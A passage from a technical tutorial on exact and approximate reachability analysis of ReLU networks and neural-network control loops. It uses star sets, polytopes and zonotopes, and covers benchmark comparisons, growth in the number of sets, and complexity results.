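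The 2020 NNV experiments on all 45 networks used two properties, numbers 3 and 4, which require the network to advise a turn in certain encounters. The times are totals over all the networks:

| Method | Property 3: networks decided | Time (s) | Property 4: networks decided | Time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact star | 45 | 1,371 | 45 | 470 |
| Approximate star | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
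| Zonotope | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Reluplex | 45 | 28,454 | 45 | 11,880 |
| ReluVal | 45 | 416 | 45 | 27 |

On the two properties, the exact star method was 21 and 25 times faster than Reluplex, this time with only four cores. But ReluVal, which bounds the outputs with intervals and splits the input set where the bounds are too loose, was faster than the exact star method on both.

The SAT and UNSAT labels in the original table must be the wrong way round. In the text, SAT means safe and UNSAT means unsafe, but the table has 3 networks under SAT and 42 under UNSAT for each property. According to the text, the approximate method also proved 29 networks safe for property 3. The table counts these 29 as UNSAT, but an over-approximation can't prove a network unsafe. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020), a separate study with a different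 program, also found 42 safe networks and 3 unsafe ones for each property.

### Solving fewer linear programs

The exact method spends much of its time solving LPs that only confirm that a neuron doesn't split. NNV avoids some of these LPs by first making a quick estimate of the range of cᵢ + Vᵢα from lower and upper bounds on each predicate variable. It adds the smallest possible value of each term to get the lower end of the range, and the largest to get the upper end. If the range doesn't include zero, no LP is necessary.

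Bak and colleagues developed this into a pre-filter for their tool nnenum. Alongside each star, the program stores a box that contains all the values of α allowed by P. The star's centre, its basis and this box define a zonotope, which is the image of a box under an affine map. The zonotope contains the star, so a neuron that doesn't split the zonotope can't split the star. If the neuron does split the zonotope, the program uses LPs to check whether it also splits the star.

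Each cut makes the star smaller, so the program also tries to shrink the box, using simple arithmetic on the new inequality alone. In the worked layer, the program finds without an LP that α₁ is between −1 and 0.465 and α₂ is between −1 and 0.697 on the piece where neuron 1 is on. The piece where neuron 1 is off touches all four sides of the original box, so its box doesn't shrink. The estimated range of neuron 2 over that piece is still −1.3824 to 0.8954, and the program needs an LP to show that the neuron is always off there.

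Bak and colleagues made three other changes:

- The program follows one path through the network to the end before starting the next. This takes less memory, and if a path leads to an unsafe output, the program can stop immediately.
- Each star carries one sample point. If the point makes a neuron's input positive, the program only has to check whether the input can also be negative, which takes one LP instead of two.
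- The program computes the ranges of all the neurons in a layer before the first cut. A neuron that doesn't split the whole star can't split any of its pieces, so the program doesn't check it again.

For property 3 on the first ACAS Xu network, the original approach took 561 seconds. Following one path at a time reduced this only to 526 seconds, because the network is safe, so the program still had to explore every path. Finding the ranges with LPs, instead of copying the star and testing both halves for emptiness, cut the time to 232 seconds. The sample point reduced it to 116 seconds, the zonotope to 80 and the early computation of ranges to 58. Shrinking the box made no difference here, but it reduced the time for property 1 on the same network from 129 to 50 seconds. With 12 threads, the property 3 run took 12 seconds.

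On a laptop, the full version decided all 180 combinations of the 45 networks and properties 1 to 4, each in under ten minutes. NNV's approximate star method could prove the property for only 68 of them. Those 68 were also easy for the exact method, so the approximation saved little time on these networks.

The number of paths still limits the method. One case had 484,555 paths and took about 11 minutes on a single thread, or 15 seconds on a server with 48 cores. For property 7, whose input set is the entire input space, nnenum explored hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation after 5,948 seconds. Neurify, a successor to ReluVal, took 804 seconds. Neurify was also much faster on property 1, because the unsafe outputs are so far from the real ones that rough bounds are enough, while an exact method still explores every path.

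Bak and colleagues tuned their changes on the same ACAS Xu networks they used for the comparison, and they acknowledge the risk of overfitting. They also did not account for rounding errors in the LP solver, so the earlier caution about tolerances applies to stars too. They expected over-approximation with refinement to work better than listing every path for large image networks. Slides titled *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* propose combining the two methods, with the program either cutting a set or replacing it with a single larger one.

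### Other activation functions and recent tools

Other piecewise linear activation functions also require only a cut and an affine map for each piece, and Antal and colleagues give the rules for several. For leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor γ, the program multiplies row i of c and V by γ instead of setting it to zero. Hard tanh keeps inputs between two limits unchanged and replaces any input outside them with the nearer limit, so a neuron can cut a star into three. The exact method also works for unbounded input sets, but Antal and colleagues had not implemented this. According to a bachelor's thesis by Link, a 2025 paper by the same three researchers extends the method to every piecewise linear activation function.

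*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) describes a new version of NNV in which a star's centre and basis vectors can be images, videos or graphs, while the predicate keeps the form Cα ≤ d. Another variant, ModelStar, lets the network's weights vary within intervals. It is exact for a layer only if no other layer's weights vary and the input is a single point. NNV3 includes both the exact star method and a sampling-based mode with probabilistic guarantees for networks with too many splitting neurons.

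Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that NNV came fifth and nnenum eleventh out of 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds a network's outputs with linear functions on a graphics processor and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. The competition scores only whether a tool proves a property or finds a counterexample within the time limit, so a tool can win without computing an output set. The analysis of a control loop requires that set as the input to the plant's next step.

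## Carrying the sets through one control cycle

To find the next reachable set, the program combines the current state set X(k) and the control set U(k) using the plant's equation, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k). The Minkowski sum of AX(k) and BU(k) adds every point of one to every point of the other. The result contains every reachable state but usually many others too, because it also pairs states with control inputs that the network doesn't output at those states.

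### The link between states and control inputs

A plant with a single state x and next state x⁺ is enough to show the problem:

x⁺ = x + u, where u = −0.5·max(0, x)

When x is negative, the controller outputs zero and the state doesn't change. When x is positive, the next state is x/2. Starting from X(0) = [−1, 1], the exact reachable sets are therefore X(1) = [−1, 0.5] and X(2) = [−1, 0.25].

The control set over X(0) is [−0.5, 0]. Adding it to X(0) as if the two were independent gives [−1.5, 1]. The lower end combines the state −1 with the control input −0.5, which the controller outputs only at x = 1. A second cycle gives [−2, 1], and after k cycles the computed set is [−1 − 0.5k, 1], although the true state never leaves [−1, 1].

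The program has to keep track of which input each state produces. Matching each piece of the control set with the states that produce it helps, but still gives too large a set. The states from 0 to 1 produce the inputs from −0.5 to 0, and adding these two intervals gives [−0.5, 1] instead of [0, 0.5].

| How the program combines states and inputs | After one cycle | After two cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
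| Each state with its own input (exact) | [−1, 0.5] | [−1, 0.25] |
| Each state with all the inputs from its piece | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Each state with all the inputs | [−1.5, 1] | [−2, 1] |

Without the link, the computation can't show that a controller stabilises a plant that doesn't settle by itself. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = ax + bu, with |a| at least 1, and the controller outputs u = Kx over the current interval. The exact computation multiplies the interval's width by |a + bK|. The unlinked one multiplies it by |a| + |bK|, which is at least 1, so the interval never shrinks, however good the controller is. For the positive states in the example, the exact factor is 0.5 and the unlinked one is 1.5.

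*Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) cites two methods that incur this loss because they assume the controller could output its extreme values at every state.

### The star update

Let ⟨c, V, P⟩ be a star of current states and ⟨c̃, Ṽ, P̃⟩ one of the control stars that the network produces from it. Both stars use the same predicate variables, and P̃ contains all the inequalities of P, so the link is intact. For any α that satisfies P̃, the state is c + Vα and the network's output at that state is c̃ + Ṽα. Substituting both into the plant's equation gives

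x⁺ = A(c + Vα) + B(c̃ + Ṽα) = (Ac + Bc̃) + (AV + BṼ)α

The next states for this piece therefore form the star

⟨Ac + Bc̃, AV + BṼ, P̃⟩

Tran and colleagues published this update in their 2019 paper on the braking car. The update takes a few matrix multiplications and additions, and no LPs. The control star must use the same variables α as the state star. If it had its own variables β, the basis matrix would be [AV BṼ] instead of AV + BṼ, and the result would be the Minkowski sum again.

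In the one-dimensional example, X(0) is the star with centre 0, basis 1 and predicate −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The network cuts it in two:

- For 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, the neuron is on and the control star has centre 0 and basis −0.5. The next state is (1 − 0.5)α = 0.5α, which covers [0, 0.5].
- For −1 ≤ α ≤ 0, the neuron is off and the control input is zero. The next state is α, which covers [−1, 0].

In the second cycle, neither star splits. The first becomes 0.25α and the second stays as it is, so their union is [−1, 0.25].

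α remains the initial state throughout this computation. For example, if the state is 0.2 after two cycles, then 0.25α = 0.2, so the loop started at 0.8. In the same way, NNV can list all the initial states that lead to a violation when it runs the exact star method on a control loop.

The update also works with the approximate star method, which replaces each cut with a triangle. The control star then has extra predicate variables, so the program must add a column of zeros to V for each one before computing AV + BṼ. In the example, the triangle has corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the plane of x and y, where y is the ReLU's output. The next state x − 0.5y is −1, 0 and 0.5 at these corners, which gives the same interval as the exact computation, [−1, 0.5]. The second cycle also gives the exact interval, [−1, 0.25]. Here an approximate control set that stays linked to the state set gives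 a tighter result than an exact control set without the link.

### The whole loop

The complete algorithm repeats the update for every control star of every current star:

```
Reach(F, A, B, X0, K):
    R[0] = list of stars that make up X0
    for k = 0 to K − 1:
        next = empty list
        for each star ⟨c, V, P⟩ in R[k]:
            for each control star ⟨c̃, Ṽ, P̃⟩ in F(⟨c, V, P⟩):
                add ⟨Ac + Bc̃, AV + BṼ, P̃⟩ to next
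        R[k+1] = next
    return R[0], ..., R[K]
```

The program has to create the list "next" once per cycle, before it goes through the current stars. Tran and colleagues' printed version empties the list for each current star, so only the last star's successors would remain. In the example, the second cycle would return either [0, 0.25] or [−1, 0], depending on the order of the stars. A safety check on such an incomplete set could miss a real violation.

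With the list in the right place, the algorithm is exact by induction. Suppose R[k] contains exactly the states reachable at cycle k. Each of these states corresponds to some α, which satisfies the predicate of at least one control star because the pieces cover the whole current star. The state's successor is therefore in R[k+1]. Conversely, every α that satisfies P̃ also satisfies P, so every point in R[k+1] is the successor of a reachable state.

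The list of sets can grow with every cycle, so users often merge them into a single set before the next cycle. Merging discards the old predicate variables, but the link between states and control inputs still holds within each cycle.

### Whether the polytope algorithm is exact

Xiang and colleagues described their 2018 polytope algorithm as exact, and their formula for the next reachable set supports this. It collects Ax(k) + Bg(x(k)) for every x(k) in the current set, where g is the network, so the same state appears in both terms. But the routine that computes the control set returns only a union of polytopes, with no record of which states produced which inputs. The algorithm then computes the new set from the formula, and the paper doesn't explain how. A program that has only the state set and the control set can only add them, which pairs every state with every input.

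Tran and colleagues raised that objection in 2019. In their braking example, the sets computed with polyhedra became too large to be useful after about two cycles. Hoang-Dung Tran and Taylor Johnson co-wrote both papers, so they presumably knew how their earlier software combined the sets.

The example in the 2018 paper shows how much the link matters in a single cycle. The output layer gives neuron 1 a weight 1.235 times as large as neuron 2's, with the opposite sign. This offsets the ratio between their inputs, so the two neurons cancel almost completely. With neurons 3 and 4 always on and a linear output layer, the controller is very nearly linear over the initial box:

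u₁ = −0.0207x₁ − 0.1330x₂

u₂ = −0.0708x₁ − 0.0682x₂

The paper describes the weights as randomly selected, but random weights would be unlikely to cancel like this. Under the plant's first mode, the exact next set has x₁ between −2.03 and 2.03 and x₂ between −1.34 and 1.34. Adding the two sets independently gives limits of ±2.24 and ±1.72. This makes the range of x₂ 29% too wide after one cycle, even though the control inputs are small.

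Polytopes themselves don't cause this error, and a program can avoid it by storing more information, such as the network's affine function with each piece of the state set. Vincent and Schwager's *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) does this for ReLU networks. Its program starts with the activation pattern at one point, uses LPs to find which inequalities form the sides of that pattern's polytope, and crosses each side to a neighbouring polytope. It stores the inequalities and the affine function for every polytope.

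Suppose a piece of the state set consists of all x with Hx ≤ g, and the network computes F(x) = Kx + r on it. The next state is then

x⁺ = (A + BK)x + Br

If A + BK is invertible, the next polytope consists of all x⁺ with H(A + BK)⁻¹(x⁺ − Br) ≤ g, so the program doesn't have to eliminate any variables. A + BK is often invertible even when K isn't, for example when a single control input steers a plant with several states. Keeping the link between state and input can therefore make the polytope method faster as well as exact.

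A program that uses this approach must not delete a control piece just because another piece contains it. In the one-dimensional example, the neuron produces only the input 0 when it is off, and the inputs from −0.5 to 0 when it is on. Deleting the smaller piece would leave the control set unchanged, but the next reachable set would lose every state from −1 to 0. The program can safely delete redundant polytopes after computing the next states.

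The other option is to carry the state and the control input together as one vector (x, u), to which the plant applies the matrix [A B]. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) use this form in their proof for control loops in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*. Hybrid zonotopes are sets in which some variables can only be −1 or 1, so one set can represent a union of sets. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) also stacks the network's input and output to get an exact set of pairs. Similarly, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, warn that the Minkowski sum only over-approximates the next set, and give an exact formula in which both terms share their variables.

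An ordinary polytope program can produce the joint vector if the network passes the state along. Each hidden layer gets one extra neuron per state variable, with a constant added to keep its input positive. These neurons are always on, so they cause no cuts, and the last layer subtracts the constant. That layer can also apply A and B, which turns the whole control cycle into one ReLU network. In the example, x + 1 is never negative over X(0), so

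x⁺ = max(0, x + 1) − 1 − 0.5·max(0, x)

Computing the output set of this network gives the next reachable set without a separate plant step in which the program could lose the link. But the polytopes between the layers have more dimensions, which makes converting between inequalities and corners slower. Vincent and Schwager similarly treat several cycles as copies of one network connected end to end. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* also analyses the controller and the plant as a single function, but computes only upper and lower bounds on each state variable.

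In the braking system, a second network reads the first network's braking command together with the car's speed and outputs the acceleration. A polytope of joint values preserves the relationship between the command and the speed, so the program can combine the two inputs exactly. Tran and colleagues make the stronger objection that combining them exactly is "unsolvable" with polyhedra or intervals, which is true if the program stores the braking commands and the speeds in separate sets. With stars, the program stacks the row for the speed on top of the row for the braking command, and both use the same α.

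### Output matrices, switched plants and disturbances

A controller often reads only some of the state variables, or combinations of them. In an adaptive cruise control example on NNV's documentation page *Neural Network Control Systems*, the plant has six state variables for two cars, and the controller reads the distance between the cars, their relative speed and the speed of the car it controls. If the controller reads an output y = Ex for some matrix E, the program passes ⟨Ec, EV, P⟩ to the network and uses the original c and V in the plant update. Different states can have the same output, but α still identifies the full state.

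For a switched plant, A and B change from cycle to cycle. The plant of Xiang and colleagues alternates between two modes on a fixed schedule, so the program only needs to use each cycle's matrices. If the schedule is unknown, the program must compute and keep the successors under every mode. If the mode depends on the state, the program first cuts the stars at the boundaries between modes, which adds rows to the predicate.

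Disturbances such as wind require new predicate variables. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where the disturbance w can take any value in the star ⟨c_w, V_w, P_w⟩. The next star is then

⟨Ac + Bc̃ + c_w, [AV + BṼ  V_w], P̃(α) and P_w(β)⟩

The separate variables β are correct here because the disturbance doesn't depend on the state. The program has to keep them in later cycles, since the controller will react to the disturbed state. It also has to add another set of variables for each new disturbance. An unknown constant, such as a driver's chosen speed, needs variables only once. Giving it new ones in every cycle would let it change during the run and make the reachable set too large. For sensor noise, the program adds the variables before it evaluates the network.

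If the disturbance w can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1 in the one-dimensional example, the two stars after the first cycle cover [−0.1, 0.6] and [−1.1, 0.1]. Each contains both positive and negative states, so the neuron splits both stars in the second cycle, whereas it splits neither without the disturbance.

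## Why the number of sets grows from cycle to cycle

When a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 acts on the one-dimensional loop x⁺ = x − 0.5·max(0, x), the neuron splits every star in two in each cycle. There are two stars after the first cycle, four after the second, and 1,048,576 after 20 cycles. Their union is still a single interval, from −3 to about 0.2.

Xiang and colleagues found in 2018 that the number of polytopes rises so quickly that the exact computation becomes intractable over long intervals.

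### The worst case

A network with N ReLU neurons turns one star into at most 2^N stars. In the next cycle, each of those goes through the network again and can produce up to 2^N more. Starting from a single star, the list after k cycles therefore has at most

(2^N)^k = 2^(Nk)

members. Treating the k cycles as one long network with Nk neurons gives the same bound. For 100 neurons and 50 cycles it is about 10^1505.

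The disturbed loop has one neuron and 2^k stars after k cycles, so it reaches the bound. Larger networks usually stay far below it.

### Why real counts are lower

Most activation patterns are empty because the neurons' boundaries divide the state space into a limited number of regions. Suppose the state has two variables and the controller has one hidden layer of 50 neurons. Each neuron's boundary is a straight line, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 regions. For 50 lines that is 1,276 regions, compared with about 10^15 on/off combinations. Over ten cycles, the geometric bound is 1,276^10, or about 10^31, compared with 2^500, or about 10^150, on/off combinations.

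*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general upper bound, on the order of n^(Ld), for the number of affine pieces in a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons each. Running the loop for k cycles multiplies the number of layers by k, so the exponent becomes Ldk. This bound is much smaller than 2^(Nk), but it still grows exponentially with the number of cycles.

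Small sets also cause fewer splits. Over a box that extends a distance r from its centre along each axis, a neuron's input differs from its value at the centre by at most r times the sum of the neuron's absolute weights. In the four-neuron layer from the polytope section, two neurons split the box when r = 1, but none do when r = 0.2, because neurons 1 and 2 only start to split it at r ≈ 0.214. A controller that pulls the states together therefore tends to reduce the number of splits per star as the run goes on.

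The splitting stops if every star ends up inside one affine region and stays there. This happens, for example, when the loop settles at an equilibrium well away from every neuron's boundary. If the equilibrium lies on a boundary, the splitting may never stop. When states spiral into such an equilibrium, wedge-shaped stars rotate around it, and the boundary keeps cutting them however small they become.

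Vincent and Schwager computed the pieces for a 12-neuron network that models a damped pendulum, with no separate plant. They ran it for 50 steps from all states within 90 degrees and 90 degrees per second of rest. This is equivalent to running a single 600-neuron network once, so the crude bound is about 10^180, and counting lines only lowers it to about 10^95. The program found 2,781 pieces in 87 seconds on a laptop. Vincent and Schwager cite a rule of thumb that the number of patterns is roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, but here that gives 360,000, which is still far too high. Much of the difference is probably due to the pendulum's tendency to come to rest.

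### More inequalities per star

Every cut also adds an inequality to the star, so a star that begins with p inequalities has at most p + Nk after k cycles. If the unsafe set adds s more, then in the worst case the safety check at cycle k consists of 2^(Nk) LPs with p + Nk + s inequalities each.

This linear growth matters much less than the growth of the list, but it slows down every LP. Tran and colleagues note that the LPs for a network take longer in the later layers because the sets there have more inequalities. In a control loop, the sets also gain inequalities from one cycle to the next, so the time per cycle can rise even if the number of stars doesn't. Disturbances add to this growth. In the disturbed loop, every cycle gives each star one more predicate variable and three more inequalities, one from the cut and two that bound the new disturbance.

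Many of the inequalities are redundant. To test one, a program removes it and maximises its left-hand side subject to the others. If the maximum doesn't exceed the right-hand side, the inequality is redundant and the program can leave it out without changing the set. This test takes one LP per inequality. Vincent and Schwager first use a quick test based on the set's bounding box, which finds about 90% of the redundant inequalities.

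### A list that doubles while the set stays the same

A loop can also produce an enormous list without any disturbance. Take the controller

u = 1 − 2·max(0, x) − 2·max(0, −x)

and a plant whose next state is the control input, x⁺ = u. The two ReLUs add up to the absolute value of x, so x⁺ = 1 − 2|x|. Let X(0) be the interval [−1, 1], written as a star with x = α and −1 ≤ α ≤ 1.

Both neurons change sign at x = 0. The first one cuts the star there, and the second then has a constant sign on each half, so only two of the four patterns produce a full piece:

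- For 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, the next state is 1 − 2α, which runs from 1 down to −1.
- For −1 ≤ α ≤ 0, the next state is 1 + 2α, which runs from −1 up to 1.

Each half has stretched to cover the whole interval again. Both stars therefore contain zero, and in the second cycle the network splits both of them:

| Initial states | State after two cycles | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 ≤ α ≤ −0.5 | 3 + 4α | [−1, 1] |
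| −0.5 ≤ α ≤ 0 | −1 − 4α | [−1, 1] |
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 0.5 | −1 + 4α | [−1, 1] |
| 0.5 ≤ α ≤ 1 | 3 − 4α | [−1, 1] |

After k cycles there are 2^k stars, and every one of them is the interval [−1, 1]. After 20 cycles, a program has more than a million copies of a set that it could describe with two numbers. Each copy has 22 inequalities, of which only two matter. (If the program finds the neurons' ranges only once per layer, before the first cut, the list is even longer, because the second neuron then cuts off extra stars that contain a single point.)

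The length of the list therefore reflects how complicated the function from initial states to current states is, not how complicated the reachable set is. In this example, that function has 2^k affine pieces, and after 20 cycles two initial states that are two millionths apart can end up at opposite ends of the interval. Finding which initial states lead to a violation requires all the pieces, but computing the reachable set requires only one.

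The list grows so fast because the loop sends x and −x to the same successor, so the new stars overlap and the boundary at zero cuts all of them. If a loop with one state variable and no disturbance never sends two states to the same successor, its stars can overlap only at their ends. Each boundary then cuts at most one star per cycle, so the list grows by at most a fixed number of stars per cycle. This limit doesn't hold with two or more state variables, because one boundary can cut many stars that lie side by side.

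### Why programs don't simply delete the duplicates

For intervals, a program can find duplicates by comparing endpoints. In general, it has to test whether one star contains another, which can be slow. The test is fairly fast if the containing set is a polytope in inequality form, since it takes one LP per inequality. A star whose basis matrix is invertible can be converted to that form with a little matrix arithmetic. But disturbances and the triangles of the approximate method add predicate variables, so the matrix is no longer square and can't be inverted.

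Testing whether one zonotope (the image of a box under an affine map) lies inside another is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Froese and colleagues describe the obvious method, which lists the corners of the inner zonotope and checks each one with an LP. A zonotope with n basis vectors in d dimensions can have on the order of n^(d−1) corners, which is manageable in the plane but comes to about 300 million for 50 basis vectors in six dimensions.

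The program also has to compare many pairs of stars, about 100 million for a list of 10,000. These comparisons miss any star that several others cover together but none contains alone. For example, the intervals [−1, 0.2] and [0, 1] together cover [−0.5, 0.5], but neither contains it. To detect this, the program would have to subtract the stars from each other, which cuts them into still more pieces.

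### What complexity theory says about the problem

Any algorithm that writes out an exponentially long list of sets takes exponential time. The safety question can still be easy to answer. In the doubling example it is trivial, because the state never leaves [−1, 1]. The question in complexity theory is whether some algorithm could always answer the safety question quickly, without producing the list.

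In the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a single network maps some input in a given polytope to an output in an unsafe polytope. The problem is in NP because, given the right activation pattern, one LP can confirm the violation. It is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so no algorithm can solve all cases in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired a gap in how the proof used real-valued inputs to represent true and false, and showed that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with just one layer and simple specifications.

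A recent construction by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns a logical formula into a network with one hidden layer. Every clause of the formula joins three conditions with "or", such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃". The network has an input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true, and "not X₃" has the value 1 − x₃. Each clause gets four neurons:

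- Three of them compute max(0, value − 1/2), one for each condition, and have output weight 2/3.
- The fourth computes max(0, average of the three values − 1/3) and has output weight −1.

If t of the three conditions are true, the first three neurons contribute t/3. The fourth subtracts (t − 1)/3 when t is at least 1, and nothing when t is 0. A clause therefore adds 1/3 to the output if it is true and nothing if it is false. Soltanalian proves that inputs between 0 and 1 never give a larger output than the best choice of zeros and ones. For a formula with m clauses, the output can reach m/3 only if some assignment makes every clause true, so a program that can verify this network can also determine whether such an assignment exists.

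Such cases don't depend on finely tuned weights, assuming that randomised algorithms can't solve all NP problems in polynomial time. Under that assumption, Soltanalian proved that the problem remains hard even after adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias. The result concerns the worst possible networks before the noise, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that the problem is usually hard for trained networks.

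These results carry over to control loops. If A is zero and B is the identity, the state after one cycle is the network's output, so checking even one cycle is NP-hard. For a given number of cycles, the problem stays in NP because one can guess the activation patterns for all the cycles at once. If the number of cycles is unlimited, the problem is undecidable.

Most controllers have only a few inputs, so it matters whether a small input dimension d makes the problem easy. For a network with L hidden layers of width n, checking every affine piece takes time on the order of n^(Ld), multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem description. This is polynomial if L and d are fixed, but its degree grows with both. With one hidden layer, doubling the width multiplies n^d by 32 for five inputs and by 1,024 for ten. A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n, with a running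 time such as 2^d·n². Computer scientists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable.

Froese and colleagues proved that verification has no such algorithm under the standard assumption FPT ≠ W[1]. Under this assumption, no algorithm can find k mutually connected nodes in an n-node graph in time f(k)·n^c, where f is any computable function and c is a constant. The proof converts a graph whose nodes have k colours into a network with k inputs and one hidden layer. If the graph has k mutually connected nodes, one of each colour, the network's maximum output is k + k(k−1)/2. Otherwise, the maximum is at least 1 lower. With three colours, for example, the verifier has to determine whether the maximum is 6 or at most 5.

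The same paper shows that depth also makes analysis difficult, since deciding whether a deep network ever has a positive output is NP-hard even with one input. A loop that runs for many cycles is also a deep network, but the result doesn't apply directly to loops with a fixed controller and plant, because they repeat the same layers, while the layers in the proof can all differ.

Froese and colleagues also concluded that checking every piece is essentially optimal. That conclusion assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which 3-SAT, the problem of solving formulas like the one above, takes time 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c > 0. In October 2026, a month after they revised the paper, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, the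 new algorithm takes time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n·log log n/√log n)

for m clauses. Any lower bound for verification that assumed ETH has lost its support, including the claim that the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d. This doesn't by itself provide a faster verifier.

The other results still hold. NP-hardness never depended on ETH, and P versus NP is still open. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], but *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that the converse was an open question, so the refutation of ETH doesn't settle whether FPT ≠ W[1].

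NP-completeness rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and only if P ≠ NP. It does not support the inference in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) that a complete verifier must take exponential time in the worst case. The refutation shows this with 3-SAT, which is NP-complete but now has an algorithm that is faster than exponential.

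The new algorithm probably won't help in practice. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that it will never beat the method today's SAT solvers use. A likely reason is that the exponent is hardly smaller than n. Even for a million variables, log log n/√log n is about 0.97 with base-2 logarithms, even before counting the unknown constant.

### Signs of trouble and first remedies

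The number of stars after each cycle is the most useful thing to record. If it levels off, the loop has probably settled. If it grows by a roughly constant factor each cycle, the growth is exponential and soon becomes unmanageable, even when the factor is modest. At a factor of 1.5, one star becomes more than 3,000 in 20 cycles. In Tran and colleagues' braking study, the number of stars also grew over time, although the run remained feasible for 50 cycles.

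It also helps to record the average number of splitting neurons per star, which should fall if the controller is bringing the states closer together. Another quick check is to compare the number of stars with the size of the smallest box that contains them all. If the number keeps doubling while the box hardly changes, as in the doubling example, many of the stars are probably redundant. If the time per LP rises, the stars probably have too many inequalities, and the program should remove the redundant inequalities.

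A simple remedy is to divide the initial set into smaller boxes and analyse each one separately. The results are still exact, and each run needs less memory. The runs also show which initial states cause the splitting. However, the total number of stars doesn't fall, and in a loop that stretches its sets, smaller boxes delay the splitting only briefly. In the doubling example, an interval that doesn't contain zero doubles in width every cycle, so halving the initial interval delays the first split by about one cycle.

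Parallel computing has a similar limit. If the list doubles every cycle, 64 cores gain only six cycles.

Discarding stars early can save much more. Like nnenum, the program can follow one path at a time, here through all the cycles, and discard the stars it has finished with. Vincent and Schwager's program also examines the pieces one at a time and stops at the first violation. On two unsafe ACAS Xu networks, it found a violation in 0.01 seconds, while the face-lattice method took 5 to 7 seconds. On two safe networks, where it had to examine every piece, it took about twice as long as the face-lattice method.

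The program can also drop any star that lies inside an earlier reachable set, provided that the loop's equations, the range of the disturbance and the unsafe set are the same in every cycle. Every state reachable from such a star is also reachable from the earlier set. In the doubling example, both stars lie inside X(0) after one cycle, so the computation ends there and proves that the state never leaves [−1, 1]. The pendulum's reachable set after 50 steps also lies inside its initial set, so a safety check of the first 50 steps covers all later ones.

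Dropping contained stars also works well for the disturbed loop. After the first cycle, the star [−0.1, 0.6] lies inside X(0) = [−1, 1], so the program drops it. It keeps [−1.1, 0.1], which splits into [−0.1, 0.15] and [−1.2, 0.1], and it can drop the first of these too. Only one star remains after each cycle, so 20 cycles produce 40 stars instead of about two million. Here the program only needs to compare each new star with X(0), so it doesn't have to search through all pairs. The union over all 20 cycles is still exact, but the program no longer has the complete reachable set for each cycle.

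## Merging sets with convex hulls, boxes and unions of boxes

In the disturbed loop x⁺ = x − 0.5·max(0, x) + w, the stars of each cycle together form a single interval. Replacing them with that interval after each cycle avoids the doubling. The reachable sets remain exact because a continuous loop with one state variable maps every interval to an interval.

With two or more state variables, the union can have bends and dents that no simple shape fits exactly. The merged set then contains states the control loop can't reach, and how many depends on the shape the program uses.

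### Merging a bent line

The bent line from the toy loop consists of the states (x, max(0, x)) for x between −1 and 1. Its convex hull is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which has area 0.5. Its interval hull is the box with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, which has area 2. A program that can keep two boxes puts one around each segment. The box around the flat segment has no area, and the other is a unit square.

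Suppose a single state is unsafe. The last two columns show whether each set contains it:

| Set | Area | Unsafe state (−0.5, 0.8) | Unsafe state (−0.2, 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0 | no | no |
| Convex hull | 0.5 | no | yes |
| Two boxes | 1 | no | no |
| One box | 2 | yes | yes |

The loop can't reach either state, but the single box excludes neither and the hull excludes only one. The two boxes exclude both and so prove both unreachable, even though the boxes' area is larger than the hull's. The hull is more precise at other points, such as (0.2, 0.9), which lies in the unit square but outside the triangle.

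More boxes give a closer fit. If the program divides the sloping segment into m equal parts, the boxes around them have a total area of 1/m, so ten boxes reduce the excess to 0.1.

### The convex hull

Xiang and colleagues replaced the union with its convex hull after every cycle, so each cycle began with a single polytope. Their proof that this is safe uses the hull of each exact reachable set. But the program feeds each hull into the next cycle, so it doesn't compute the exact sets after the first merge, and the proof needs one more step.

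Let G map each state to its successor, and let H(k) be the merged set at cycle k. If H(k) contains X(k), then G(H(k)) contains G(X(k)), which is X(k+1). H(k+1) is the convex hull of G(H(k)), so it also contains X(k+1). Since H(0) contains X(0), H(k) contains X(k) at every cycle. The argument only requires that a merged set contain everything it replaces, so it also applies to boxes and the other shapes below.

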